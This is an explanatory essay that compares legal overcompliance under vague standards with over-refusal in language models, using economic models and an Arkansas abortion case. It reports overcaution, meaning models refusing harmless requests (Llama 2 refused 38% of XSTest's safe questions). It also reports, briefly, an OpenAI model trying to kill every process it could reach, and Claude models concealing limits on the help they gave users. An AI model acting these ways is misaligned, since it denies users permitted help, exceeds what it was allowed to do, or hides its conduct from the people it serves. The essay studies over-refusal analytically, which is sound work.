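# Overcompliance under Vague Standards and Over-Refusal in Language Models

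## The problem in law and in language models

Overcompliance means taking more care, or giving up more conduct, than is best for society, in order to avoid a penalty. Economists and lawyers expect it where a legal standard is unclear and authorities punish people for crossing the line but not for staying too far behind it. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of a penalty aimed at something else deters lawful conduct, especially speech. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes refuse requests that their developers' policies would have them answer. Researchers call this over-refusal. Its resemblance to overcompliance raises the questions of whether the two have the same cause and whether the legal remedies would work on models.

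On September 16, 2024, Emily Waldorf, 17 weeks pregnant, arrived at a hospital in Fayetteville, Arkansas, with her cervix open. The investigative news organization ProPublica reports that her doctors told her she was about to miscarry, that her risk of a life-threatening infection would rise while they waited, and that the standard of care was to empty her womb quickly. They did not do so. The fetus still had a heartbeat, and Arkansas Statutes *§ 5-61-304* makes abortion a felony, with up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, "except to save the life of a pregnant woman in a medical emergency". It was unclear whether Waldorf's condition was already an emergency in the legal sense or was only becoming one. A lawyer who took up her case urged the hospital to treat her. The lawyer recalls the hospital's general counsel replying that "we cannot rule out the possibility of an overzealous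 prosecutor". On the fifth day, the hospital sent Waldorf by ambulance to Kansas, four hours away. According to ProPublica, prosecutors in states with such bans had never charged a doctor for treating a miscarriage in the way Waldorf's doctors had described.

A user might ask a language model how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program written in the Python programming language. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as its example of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) had earlier paired killing a Python process with killing a person, in a test of 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original standing instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Those models are long out of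 date, but one of the answers is still instructive. Asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 mentioned the game in its answer but still declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life".

### Rules, standards and two kinds of error

A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, fixes in advance what is forbidden. A standard, such as a ban on "unreasonable speed", leaves a court to decide that afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), a survey of the economic literature, defines the difference by this timing alone. For example, lawmakers can list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, or forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave courts to decide after a spill whether the substance was hazardous. The difference is one of degree. If everyone knows that judges will follow a particular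 government study of the dangers, the standard works almost like a rule, whatever its wording.

Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone has to do the studies first, but less work to follow and apply. So Kaplow favors rules for conduct that recurs often, like the disposal of dry-cleaning fluids, and standards where situations vary so much that each one is rare. He also expects people to behave better under rules, because when they can easily learn what the law requires, fewer give up acceptable conduct out of fear and fewer engage in harmful conduct in the mistaken belief that they will escape a penalty. Vagueness can therefore increase both kinds of error, and Kaplow notes that great uncertainty may even lead people to take too little care.

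The Arkansas exception is a standard, whereas a list of qualifying diagnoses would be a rule. A developer can likewise forbid a model to help make certain listed nerve agents, which is a rule, or to help with "serious harm", which is a standard. Kaplow's reasoning partly supports each approach. Users ask a chatbot for almost anything, which favors standards, but they also ask for many of the same things millions of times, which favors rules.

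Whoever applies a standard can err by acting wrongly or by wrongly holding back. In July 2026 OpenAI described an example of the first error, in which an internal model found several stuck programs and tried to kill every process it had permission to kill. According to Schmalbach's *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung*, the command timed out and killed nothing. OpenAI still classified the incident and published an account of it. If a model had instead refused to explain how to stop one stuck program, the user would have looked up the answer elsewhere, and there would have been no incident to classify.

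Wrongly holding back is usually harder to see than wrongly acting, because a harmful act has a date, a victim and somebody to blame, while a needless refusal leaves no such event to point to. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, a study of political censorship in language models, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that observers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user who met a refusal sees it. In medicine the patient may suffer visibly, as Waldorf did, but the illness is the immediate cause, and it is hard to prove what earlier treatment would have changed.

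Penalties often depend on which errors people can see. Under the Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code*, a doctor who performs an unlawful abortion faces a felony charge, a civil penalty of at least $100,000 and the loss of their license. A patient has far less leverage against a hospital that wrongly withholds care. The Texas Tribune (2026), reporting on one woman's complaint under the federal law on emergency treatment, described such complaints as among the few legal tools open to women in her position. A scheme has asymmetric penalties when it punishes wrongly acting much more than wrongly holding back.

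### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, and at this stage it has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency afterwards, usually by combining several methods.

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. For a request x and a target answer made of words y₁ to yₙ, training minimizes the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, earlier words), where π is the probability that the model gives to each next word. The model can learn to refuse from a small number of pairs in which a harmful request is answered with a polite refusal. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary exchanges and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. The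 two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones rose above 20%.

Lu and colleagues explain the spillover with a proportionality, ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x). Training the model to give answer y to request x also raises the probability of y for another request x′, in proportion to K, which measures how strongly a training step on one request affects the model's output on the other. They found that K was high between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes and barely changed during training. A refusal learned on a question about "terminating" people one dislikes would therefore spread to a manager's question about eliminating jobs.

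Reward training scores answers the model produces itself, rather than giving it answers to copy as fine-tuning does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Other language models can do much of the comparing instead of people. Only this stage has anything like a penalty, because a harmful answer can lose more points than a needless refusal.

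Developers give graders criteria by writing behavior specifications, documents that describe how a model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents also guide the people who write training examples. Like most statutes, they contain both rules and standards.

A separate program called a classifier may also read the request or the draft answer, estimate whether it belongs to a forbidden category, and block it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. The user then sees a refusal even if the language model would have answered. Liu and colleagues encountered such blocks on the platform serving the Chinese model Qwen and counted them as refusals. Standing instructions also affect how often a model refuses. When Röttger and colleagues removed the ones Meta first supplied with Llama 2, the share of safe questions it fully refused fell from 38%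 to 14% without retraining.

A refusal can thus come from imitation, reward, instructions or a filter, and of these only reward closely resembles a legal penalty.

### The argument from law to models

The claim that models over-refuse for the same reason people overcomply rests on several premises, and each could be false even if the others are true.

1. The standard of harm is vague: for many requests, nothing available beforehand settles how a grader would judge an answer.
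2. Penalties are asymmetric: in training or evaluation, a harmful answer costs much more than a needless refusal.
3. A model responds to these penalties as a legal subject responds to legal ones.
4. The resulting refusals are excessive by the developer's own policy.
5. Legal remedies for overcompliance act on the same cause, and so would reduce over-refusal.

Disagreement is the best evidence of vagueness. If trained graders using the same specification split over a request, the standard is vague there. By that test the Python question is a bad example of vagueness, because Röttger and colleagues wrote their safe questions to be clearly safe and attributed the refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. In Fayetteville the doctors understood the patient's condition, but the hospital's lawyers were unsure about the law. Even in law people dispute whether a standard is vague. Arkansas legislators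 voted in 2025 to define a medical emergency by "reasonable medical judgment", and their bill stated that this standard had never proved vague, according to the Arkansas Senate's *Legislature Votes to Clarify Meaning of Medical Emergency During Pregnancies*.

To check for asymmetry in the scoring, one would look at the reward for each kind of answer, the instructions to graders, and the mix of training examples. The basic recipe that Lu and colleagues tested is lopsided because it contains 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests and no deliberate examples of answering harmless requests that resemble them. The 20,000 ordinary exchanges keep the model from refusing everything, but they do little to stop it from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

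Developers may also face asymmetric penalties. Liu and colleagues point out that companies liable for letting forbidden content through, but not for blocking too much, have reason to do so. In that case the developer is the overcompliant party, and the model's refusals result from the developer's caution. A remedy would then have to change the penalties the developer faces.

The argument depends most on its premise about how models respond, which is also its least obvious premise. A hospital lawyer looks ahead to a possible prosecution, whereas a model has already been trained by the time a user writes to it and may refuse out of habit, without weighing penalties. If a model behaves like a legal subject, its refusals should depend on the probability of harm and the size of the penalty, and should become rarer when someone with authority gives permission. If refusals instead spread from one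 request to others that resemble it, they should depend on wording. Experiments can vary the wording of requests while holding these other factors fixed, or the reverse. They can also change the penalty for refusing during training and measure how often the model then refuses.

One recent result doesn't fit the comparison with law well. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of small models that organizations run on their own machines, found that invoking legal authority in a prompt made refusals more common. It cites a cybersecurity study in which explicit authorization had the same effect. A doctor with a court's permission would presumably be less hesitant to act. But the result isn't decisive, because anyone can type a claim of authority, and a cautious human gatekeeper might also be suspicious of one.

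Showing that refusals are excessive requires comparing them with the developer's policy, but test sets like XSTest use their makers' judgment instead. The two surely agree on the Python question, but they may differ on questions about the private details of fictional characters, where GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the prompts. It also helps to know whether a model can draw the relevant distinction. Liu and colleagues had Chinese-developed models classify political requests instead of helping with them. They found that the models could tell criticism of a government from organizing against it but still refused to help with some of the criticism, so an inability to see the difference does not explain those refusals.

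Remedies for language models have to be tested in trials that give a model an explicit list of permitted requests, or a chance to ask what the user means, and measure both kinds of error. Success would not prove the rest of the argument, since clearer examples would also help a model that merely confuses words. The legal remedies are not fully proven either. Texas amended its exception in 2025 to make clear that a risk need not be imminent before a doctor acts. *These Texas doctors want to make sure people know their abortion rights* (Aldridge, 2026) reported that, more than a year later, experts still said it would take time to see whether the change saved lives.

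### Three meanings of over-refusal

People complain of over-refusal in at least three situations, and the legal analogy applies differently to each. The first is mistaken refusal, in which the model refuses a request that it should answer under the developer's policy. Refusing the Python question is an example. Only mistaken refusals are over-refusal in the strict sense.

In other cases the model does what its developer wants and the user objects to the policy. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in the technical document accompanying new Claude models, that the models would limit their help with building frontier language models without notifying the user. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded the outcry and the company's apology. Anthropic promised to end the concealment by making the safeguards visible. Someone who thinks the restriction itself is wrong disagrees with the policy, and training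 the model to recognize harmless requests better would not resolve that disagreement.

A developer may also keep a deliberate margin of safety. For example, a filter might block every detailed question about growing a dangerous pathogen. Its designers know it will block some vaccine researchers, and they accept this in order to prevent a rare catastrophe. The margin may still be too wide, but showing this requires comparing the harm the refusals cause with the harm they prevent, not just counting the harmless requests refused.

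The reason for a real refusal can be hard to identify. Liu and colleagues gave models lawful, nonviolent political requests that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, and Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the setting was China. That pattern looks like policy. But the models also refused requests that involved only criticism, with no help organizing anyone, and the refusals alone don't show whether these may have been mistakes by the model or a safety margin chosen by a company that fears its regulator.

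Waldorf's case can be described in the same ways. If Live Action, an anti-abortion group, is right that no law forbade inducing her labor, the hospital's refusal was a mistake. If the hospital's lawyers read the statute correctly, the hospital obeyed a law that many people dislike. If they thought treatment was probably lawful but preferred to wait for signs of infection, they kept a margin of legal safety by putting the patient at risk. The right description depends on what the exception means. At the end of September 2026, a judge was still considering a challenge to the ban (Vrbin, 2026, *Arkansas judge weighing future of lawsuit challenging state's abortion ban*).

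## Economic models of compliance with an uncertain standard

Since the 1980s, economists have modeled how people behave when they have to guess where a court will draw the line, as the hospital's lawyers in Fayetteville did. They soon found that this uncertainty can make people take too little care as well as too much. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out when to expect each from a party that cares only about its average profit.

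### The model

A party chooses how far to take some activity, x. For example, a railroad's engines throw sparks into neighboring fields, and x is the risk of a fire. The railroad gains from a higher x because it can run more trains and spend less on spark arresters. This gain, B(x), grows more slowly as x rises. L(x) is the expected cost to everyone else. The best level for society, x*, makes B(x) − L(x) as large as possible. At x*, a small increase in risk benefits the railroad as much as it costs the neighbors, so B′(x*) = L′(x*).

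A court sets a limit, z, on risk. Under a rule of full damages, a railroad pays for all the harm, L(x), if its risk x is above z, and pays nothing otherwise. If the limit is x* and everyone knows it, the railroad chooses exactly x*. Up to the limit, extra risk is profitable and creates no liability. Past it, the railroad pays for all the harm, and the extra harm exceeds the extra gain.

Now suppose the railroad learns z only after it has chosen x. Beforehand it knows only how likely each possible limit is. F(x) is the probability that the limit turns out to be lower than x, which is also the chance that a court finds the railroad liable. Its expected profit is

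P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Differentiating this, and using B′(x*) = L′(x*), gives the railroad's incentive at the social optimum:

P′(x*) = [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

The term [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) is the part of any extra harm that the railroad expects not to pay for. A slightly higher risk increases the neighbors' losses by L′(x*), but the railroad pays only if the court finds against it. This encourages the railroad to take more risk, as a low chance of arrest does a thief.

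F′(x*)L(x*) encourages caution. F′(x*) is the rate at which the chance of liability rises with x, and L(x*) is the amount the railroad pays if it is liable. Taking slightly more risk makes the railroad slightly more likely to pay for all the harm, including harm it would have caused at a lawful level of risk. If this effect is the stronger one, the sum is negative, and the railroad can raise its profit by cutting its risk below x*, which is overcompliance. A positive sum means undercompliance.

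Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, illustrates the same conflict with a numerical example. A firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. Changing its operations would reduce the damage to $5 million, saving society an expected $10,000. Without the change, the firm has a 25% chance of having to pay for the damage if a leak occurs. If the change cuts that chance to 10%, the firm's expected liability falls from $15,000 to $5,000, and its saving equals society's. If the chance falls only to 20%, the firm saves $5,000 and has too little reason to act. If it falls to 5%, the firm saves $12,500, so it would pay up to that much for a precaution worth $10,000 to society.

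### A worked example

Suppose a fire would do $1 million of damage, so L(x) = x in millions of dollars, and the railroad's gain is B(x) = 2x − 5x². Then L′(x) = 1 and B′(x) = 2 − 10x, which are equal at x* = 0.10, a 10% risk of fire. Suppose also that the limit follows a normal distribution centered on 0.10. The court is then as likely to be too lenient as too strict, so F(x*) = 0.5.

With a standard deviation of 0.02, the density at the center is F′(x*) = 0.399/0.02, or about 19.9. The incentive at the optimum is 0.5 − 19.9 × 0.10, or about −1.5, so the railroad overcomplies. Its choice of x solves P′(x) = 0, which gives 2 − 10x = F(x) + xF′(x). The solution is about x = 0.081, where the left side is 1.19 and the right side is 0.17 + 1.02.

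If the standard deviation is 0.10 and everything else stays the same, F′(x*) is only 3.99. The incentive becomes 0.5 − 0.40 = +0.10, and the railroad chooses about 0.106, which is slight undercompliance.

| Standard deviation of the limit | Risk chosen under full damages | Chance of liability under full damages | Risk chosen under incremental damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.085 | 7% | 0.112 |
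| 0.02 | 0.081 | 17% | 0.118 |
| 0.05 | 0.089 | 41% | 0.128 |
| 0.08 | 0.100 | 50% | 0.134 |
| 0.10 | 0.106 | 52% | 0.136 |

(Incremental damages, in the last column, are a milder rule that charges a violator only for the harm beyond the limit.)

Under full damages, the railroad is most cautious when the uncertainty is moderate. If it knows the limit almost exactly, it can safely go close to it. If the limit could be almost anywhere, a little extra care hardly reduces its chance of liability.

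The undercompliance in the bottom row is somewhat suspect, though. A normal distribution centered at 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10 has 16% of its weight below zero, so a court would have a one-in-six chance of finding a violation by a railroad that poses no fire risk. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, found the same weakness in Craswell and Calfee's own simulations, where undercompliance appeared mostly with distributions too wide to plausibly represent legal uncertainty.

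A geometric argument in an appendix to the 1985 paper helps explain why. When harm is proportional to x, as it is here, the direction depends on whether x*F′(x*) is larger than 1 − F(x*), which equals one half here. A rectangle that runs from zero to x* and is as tall as the distribution's peak has area x*F′(x*). If no possible limit is below zero, the left half of a symmetric, single-peaked distribution fits inside this rectangle, so the rectangle's area is at least one half. The push toward caution is then at least as strong as the push toward risk, so undercompliance in this example requires a court that might punish people for doing nothing.

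The most obvious of the more realistic causes of undercompliance is poor detection. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02, which gave clear overcompliance, but enforcers notice only one violation in four. F(x) and F′(x) both shrink to a quarter, and the incentive at the optimum becomes 0.875 − 0.499 = +0.38. The railroad chooses a risk of about 0.175, not far below the 0.20 it would choose if it never had to pay. So a claim that vagueness causes overcompliance also needs evidence about how often violators are caught and what a slight violation costs them.

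### The size of the penalty and the fear of it

Under incremental damages, a violator pays only L(x) − L(z), the harm beyond what the limit allowed. A railroad just over the limit owes almost nothing, so it gains nothing by leaving a safety margin. The term F′(x*)L(x*) drops out, and the incentive at the optimum is [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*), which is never negative. The last column of the table shows that the railroad undercomplies at every level of uncertainty. Overcompliance in this model therefore comes from the jump in the penalty at the limit, combined with uncertainty about where the limit is.

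Courts use both rules. Calfee and Craswell note that courts often award incremental damages when they know exactly what harm a lawful act would have caused. When compliance would only have made an accident less likely, courts sometimes make the careless party pay for the whole accident.

Many penalties don't depend on harm at all. With a fixed fine K, the incentive at the optimum is L′(x*) − KF′(x*), so a large enough fine produces overcompliance even when uncertainty is wide. In the railroad example with a standard deviation of 0.10, any fixed fine above about $250,000 is enough. The Texas abortion penalties are of this kind, because they don't shrink when a doctor misses the line by only a little. (A developer's choice of penalty for harmful answers similarly helps to fix a model's refusal threshold, the probability of harm above which refusing scores better than answering.)

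So far the railroad has been risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 10% chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $100,000. Most individuals would pay more than $100,000 to avoid that gamble. In a second appendix, Calfee and Craswell show that under full damages such risk aversion strengthens the incentive to overcomply, since extra care lowers the chance of liability. It doesn't guarantee overcompliance, because it may only weaken an incentive to undercomply.

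Economists usually treat large companies as indifferent to risk because their shareholders can spread their money over many firms. A doctor can't spread the risk of a prison sentence that way, and Frederick Schauer's theory of chilled speech is about this sort of fear. Raskolnikov adds that the probabilities are themselves uncertain, especially in close cases. A lawyer who puts a client's chances at 95% is usually fairly sure of the number, while one who calls a case fifty-fifty may concede that it could be forty-sixty. Clients who dislike this added uncertainty have another reason to avoid close cases. He also warns that the standard method of valuing risk is accurate only for small risks or special distributions, so nobody has a good general estimate of how much caution risk adds.

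### Three corrections

Calfee and Craswell describe several ways to bring the party back to x*. One is to change the penalty for a slight violation and leave everything else alone. Let D be the amount that a party owes when it has barely crossed the line, with the penalty rising from there in step with the additional harm. The incentive at the optimum is then [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)D, which is zero when

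D = L′(x*) × [1 − F(x*)]/F′(x*).

For the railroad with a standard deviation of 0.02, D is about $25,000, compared with $100,000 under full damages. With a standard deviation of 0.10, D is about $125,000, so in that case the penalty for a bare violation should increase.

Cutting all penalties by the same proportion is less safe. When the standard deviation is 0.02, charging 40% of full damages also makes 0.10 the most profitable choice, but only narrowly. The railroad expects to earn about $130,000 at 0.10, compared with about $128,000 if it ignores the limit and runs a 16% risk of fire. A slightly larger cut would make ignoring the limit more profitable.

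Economists who study punishment usually give the opposite advice, which is to multiply damages by one over the chance of punishment to make up for the violators who escape. In Craswell's toxic leak example, the chance is at most 25%, so the multiplier would be at least four. But if the precaution cuts the chance from 25% to 10%, plain damages give the firm the right incentive, and under a constant multiplier of four a $10,000 precaution would save the firm $40,000. The best constant multiplier is 2 if the chance falls only to 20%, and 0.8 if it falls to 5%. The usual formula works if a court recalculates the multiplier for each defendant, but then defendants who behaved better, and were less likely to be punished, face a larger multiplier.

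A court or legislature can also move the nominal standard, meaning the center of the distribution of possible limits. If the railroad's limits are centered on 0.125 instead of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the railroad keeps a margin below the standard and chooses 0.10, the level society wants. The best official standard is then looser than the conduct society wants, contrary to the common recommendation to set a legal standard at the best level of care. When parties overcomply, a shift in the standard moves their conduct in the same direction but by less. When they undercomply, tightening the standard usually helps, though it can backfire if the distribution falls off very steeply. Moving the standard by a chosen amount is difficult in practice because legislatures mostly change nominal standards by changing words, and little is known about how a new jury instruction shifts the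 verdicts people expect.

The third correction is to pay parties that do better than the standard. A railroad above the limit pays L(x) − L(z), and a railroad below it receives L(z) − L(x). Its expected profit is then B(x) − L(x) plus the average value of L(z), which its own conduct can't affect. It therefore chooses the socially optimal x, the one that maximizes B(x) − L(x), however uncertain the limit is. Each unit of extra care earns the railroad exactly what it is worth to the neighbors, with no extra gain from crossing the limit. The court also doesn't have to estimate F(x*) or F′(x*), which the other two corrections require. The drawback is that every railroad, not just the suspected violators, would have to come before the court to pay or be paid.

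### Compliance as a chance of success

All of these results compare conduct with a social optimum, but often nobody knows what the optimum is. Raskolnikov, a tax scholar, gives an example from American tax law. Companies that move abroad avoid a punitive tax regime if they have "substantial business activities" in the new country, but no theory establishes how much activity is best for society. He proposes measuring compliance instead by the probability that the authorities would uphold what the party did, as lawyers already do when they advise clients.

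The effect of uncertainty looks much simpler when measured by the party's chance of success. In one of Craswell and Calfee's simulations, the optimum and the average limit are both 500. With a standard deviation of 400, the party chooses exactly 500 and has an even chance of success. At 100 it chooses 407 and succeeds 82% of the time, and at 10 it chooses 476 and succeeds 99% of the time. As the law becomes clearer, the party's choice first falls below 500 and then moves back toward it, but its chance of success rises throughout. Raskolnikov reports the same pattern in 31 of the 40 scenarios with symmetric distributions. In the other nine, the pattern failed only when uncertainty was so high that the outcome was unsettled even for perfect conduct or outright evasion.

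He uses this result to argue against a belief he attributes to regulators, that vague law frightens people into complying. In his model, a company must transfer "substantially all" of its assets to get a tax benefit, and the average view of the threshold is 50%. With moderate uncertainty, the company transfers 60% and has an 84% chance of qualifying. With low uncertainty, it transfers 55% and has a 98% chance. Clarity therefore makes the company more likely to comply, but an official who looked only at the transfers would think it had made the company bolder.

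These results come from simulations rather than proofs, and a high chance of success does not show that conduct is good for society. A hospital that turned away every doubtful case would have a nearly perfect record by this measure. In the simulations, once uncertainty is already fairly low, reducing it further lets parties move closer to the line with less risk of crossing it. This suggests that clarifying a standard can reduce overcompliance without causing more violations.

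Raskolnikov also describes a process that would reduce caution over time. Lawyers first advise that transferring 80% of the assets should be enough. Some deals go ahead, the regulator doesn't object, and the lawyers begin to treat 80% as certain and to approve somewhat less. In his deliberately extreme illustration, the true chance of success falls from 91% to 19% while clients think the standard has relaxed. He bases this account on experience in practice and conversations with lawyers, not on data. The process also requires someone to act first and go unchallenged. If the risk of a felony charge deters everyone from going first, advisers have no unchallenged cases to support more relaxed advice.

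### When uncertainty hurts firms

In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov calculate the effect of uncertainty on the firm, not on social welfare. Their main example is a livestock farm that must decide how much of its waste to capture to avoid being a "significant" polluter. Enforcement is targeted, so the farm is more likely to face a penalty the further it falls short of the regulator's eventual reading of the standard.

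Suppose the farm captures 50% of its waste, and the law will turn out to require either 40% or 60%, with equal odds. The farm will miss by 10 percentage points half the time, so its average shortfall is 5 points. If the law will instead require either 20% or 80%, the average requirement is still 50%, but the average shortfall is 15 points. The farm suffers more for missing the stricter standard and gets no credit for exceeding the more lenient one. Greater uncertainty about the law therefore costs the farm money even if it is indifferent to risk. The same holds for uncertainty about the facts, such as errors in measuring pollution, and for fines that grow with the size of the violation.

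Uncertainty about the inspection rate or the size of the fine does not cause this harm. The farm's expected costs depend on the average rate, so a wider range around the same average leaves them unchanged. A government that wants to keep firms uncertain would therefore do less harm by being vague about inspections than about the law.

The effect reverses when a firm needs advance permission from a cautious regulator that approves a plan only if it clearly exceeds the standard. A plan to capture 50% then has a better chance if the standard might be 20% or 80% than if it might be 40% or 60%. The plan clearly exceeds a 20% standard but may not clearly exceed a 40% one, and the regulator would refuse it at either 60% or 80%.

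Baker and Raskolnikov think that targeted enforcement explains the result of a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which three quarters of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on tax planning. Ordinary risk aversion among the managers who answered would also explain it. A vaguer law that costs firms money does not necessarily make society worse off, since it might also make them pollute less.

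### How uncertainty can help society

The railroad model assumes one type of railroad and one best level of risk. Real people differ, but a single clear standard treats them alike. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* that vagueness can partly make up for this by drawing on what people know about themselves.

In their model, people choose how much care to take, and the cost of care varies from person to person. Under a known standard, almost everyone does exactly what the standard requires. People with low costs have no reason to do more, even though it would be worthwhile, while many with high costs do more than is worthwhile. In the main numerical example, everyone whose cost of care is up to four times the average takes the same amount of care, and fewer than 5% of people have higher costs. If the standard is uncertain, there is no longer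 a set level beyond which extra care brings people no benefit. They weigh each bit of care against its cost to them, so those with lower costs take more. The paper calls this the smoothing channel.

A second effect, the projection channel, works through people's beliefs about the standard. Someone told to take "reasonable" care has to guess what is reasonable for an average person, and their best evidence is often their own situation. People who find care easy will therefore infer a stricter standard than people who find it hard. Both groups are partly wrong about the law, but their errors move them toward the level of care that suits them.

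In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's example, a little uncertainty raises the total cost of accidents and precautions, because people take extra care to be safe. A moderate amount lowers the total almost to the ideal, and a large amount raises it above its level with no uncertainty. The amount that helps depends on how people's costs vary, which a legislature would seldom know.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, reaches a similar conclusion for a choice between acting and not acting. European competition law exempts certain agreements between firms whose market shares are below 30%, but firms can't predict precisely what share the authorities will measure. A firm with 25% therefore risks a penalty, and a firm with 35% might escape one, so each goes ahead only if the agreement is worth enough to it. Near the threshold, uncertainty deters low-value agreements but not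 high-value ones, even though the authority can't tell them apart. Lang's result differs from Craswell and Calfee's partly because firms in this model differ in how much they gain, and partly because the authority accounts for the uncertainty when it chooses its threshold.

Both arguments assume that whoever decides also receives the benefit of acting. This isn't true of a hospital weighing the risk of prosecution against a patient's need, or of a company whose model refuses a user. Suppose the railroad keeps only half of B(x) and its passengers get the rest. If it knows the limit is 0.10, it still chooses a risk of 0.10, because it gains from taking more risk and faces no liability up to that point. If the limit is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the railroad chooses a risk of about 0.07, while one that kept the whole gain would choose 0.106. The best level for society is 0.10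 in both cases. The same vagueness therefore produces slight undercompliance in someone acting for their own benefit but marked overcompliance in someone acting mostly for others, and a high value to the patient or user does little to reduce that overcompliance.

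## How free speech law treats vague and overbroad rules

A newspaper that accuses a sheriff of taking bribes is in much the same position as the railroad that keeps only half its gains. The newspaper may sell a few more copies, but most of the benefit goes to voters, many of whom never buy the paper. If the sheriff sues, only the newspaper pays. Even a moderately unclear libel law should therefore make publishers much too careful. American judges worried about this well before economists modeled it. The US First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and since the 1950s the Supreme Court has often read it to guard against laws that deter people from lawful speech, as well as laws that ban speech directly.

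### Vague laws and overbroad laws

A law is vague when people can't tell what it covers, and overbroad when it covers too much, even if its wording is clear. A city that bans "annoying" signs from its park has a vague law. A ban on all signs is clear but overbroad, because it forbids many signs that people have a right to hold up. Plenty of laws have both defects, since officials can usually apply a vague phrase to protected speech. A better definition fixes vagueness, but an overbroad law has to forbid less. A filter that blocks every detailed question about growing a pathogen is also overbroad. Its rule is already clear, so explaining it better wouldn't help a vaccine researcher whose question it blocks.

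Anyone accused of a crime can argue that the law is too vague, whether or not it concerns speech. Vague laws can unfairly punish people who could not have known what was forbidden, and they let officials choose whom to prosecute. In speech cases, courts also consider the danger that a vague law will chill speech, and they apply a stricter test. Overbreadth challenges are available only in speech cases, according to *Chill*, a 2026 Texas Law Review article on the current state of the doctrine.

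People can normally complain in court only about violations of their own rights. The overbreadth doctrine is an exception. A person whose own speech the government may lawfully punish can still defeat a law by showing that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its legitimate uses. The defendant in United States v. Hansen (2023) had sold noncitizens a false promise that adult adoption would make them citizens, and a jury convicted him of encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. He argued that the statute would also cover someone who simply urged an undocumented relative to stay. The Court considered this argument but rejected it by reading the statute narrowly.

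Courts hear such a defendant because the people an overbroad law silences rarely sue. They haven't spoken, so they face no charges, and few would pay for a lawsuit over the right to make one remark. A defendant facing prison has a lawyer and a strong reason to fight. If he wins, the court strikes down the whole law, including its proper uses, which is why the Supreme Court calls overbreadth "strong medicine". The Court does not apply the doctrine to advertising because it thinks the profit motive makes advertisers hard to deter. This exception makes economic sense because an advertiser keeps much of the gain from its own speech.

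### From loyalty oaths to "breathing space"

The word "chill" entered First Amendment law with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952). Oklahoma required its employees to swear, among other things, that they had not belonged in the past five years to any organization on the U.S. attorney general's list of communist fronts and subversive groups. When some faculty and staff at a state college did not take the oath, a taxpayer sued to stop their pay. The Court struck the oath down because Oklahoma's courts had read it to exclude even people who joined a listed group without knowing what it was. Justice Felix Frankfurter, concurring, wrote that the harm went beyond the employees in the case, because such an oath had "an unmistakable tendency to chill that free play of the spirit" among teachers and would make future teachers timid about what they joined.

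The Oklahoma oath was flawed because it treated innocent members of listed organizations like guilty ones. It was not especially vague, since the state's highest court had tied it to existing lists. But people who had joined earlier might have had no idea which organizations the attorney general would list, so the safest course for a future teacher was to join nothing.

NAACP v. Button (1963) concerned a Virginia law against soliciting legal business. Virginia's courts read the law as making it a crime to tell people that their rights had been violated and refer them to particular lawyers. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, brought its school desegregation suits this way. The Court held that First Amendment freedoms "need breathing space to survive", so the government may regulate speech only "with narrow specificity". It added that the threat of punishment can deter speech almost as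 well as punishment itself.

Baggett v. Bullitt (1964) concerned vagueness more directly. Washington State made teachers swear to promote respect for the flag and for American institutions, and the Court questioned whether a professor who had sworn this could still criticize the Supreme Court. It reasoned that conscientious people could protect themselves only by avoiding anything the oath might forbid. A vague law therefore restricts most heavily the people least likely to break it. The Court did not think a fair-minded prosecutor's willingness to leave harmless professors alone would solve the problem, because the risk of prosecution would remain. The hospital's lawyer in Fayetteville reasoned the same way about overzealous prosecutors.

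### Schauer's argument

These opinions asserted that speech needs extra room but did not fully explain why. Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) gives the standard explanation. He considers a libel law to be working as intended when it discourages lies, and uses "chilling effect" to mean that it also discourages true stories.

His argument starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Witnesses misremember, juries misjudge, and lawyers can't be sure how a judge will read a phrase. Some of these mistakes punish protected speech, and others leave unprotected speech unpunished. People know this before they speak, so even someone whose speech is lawful has reason to fear punishment. If courts were perfectly accurate and cost nothing to use, a clear law would deter only the speech it was meant to deter.

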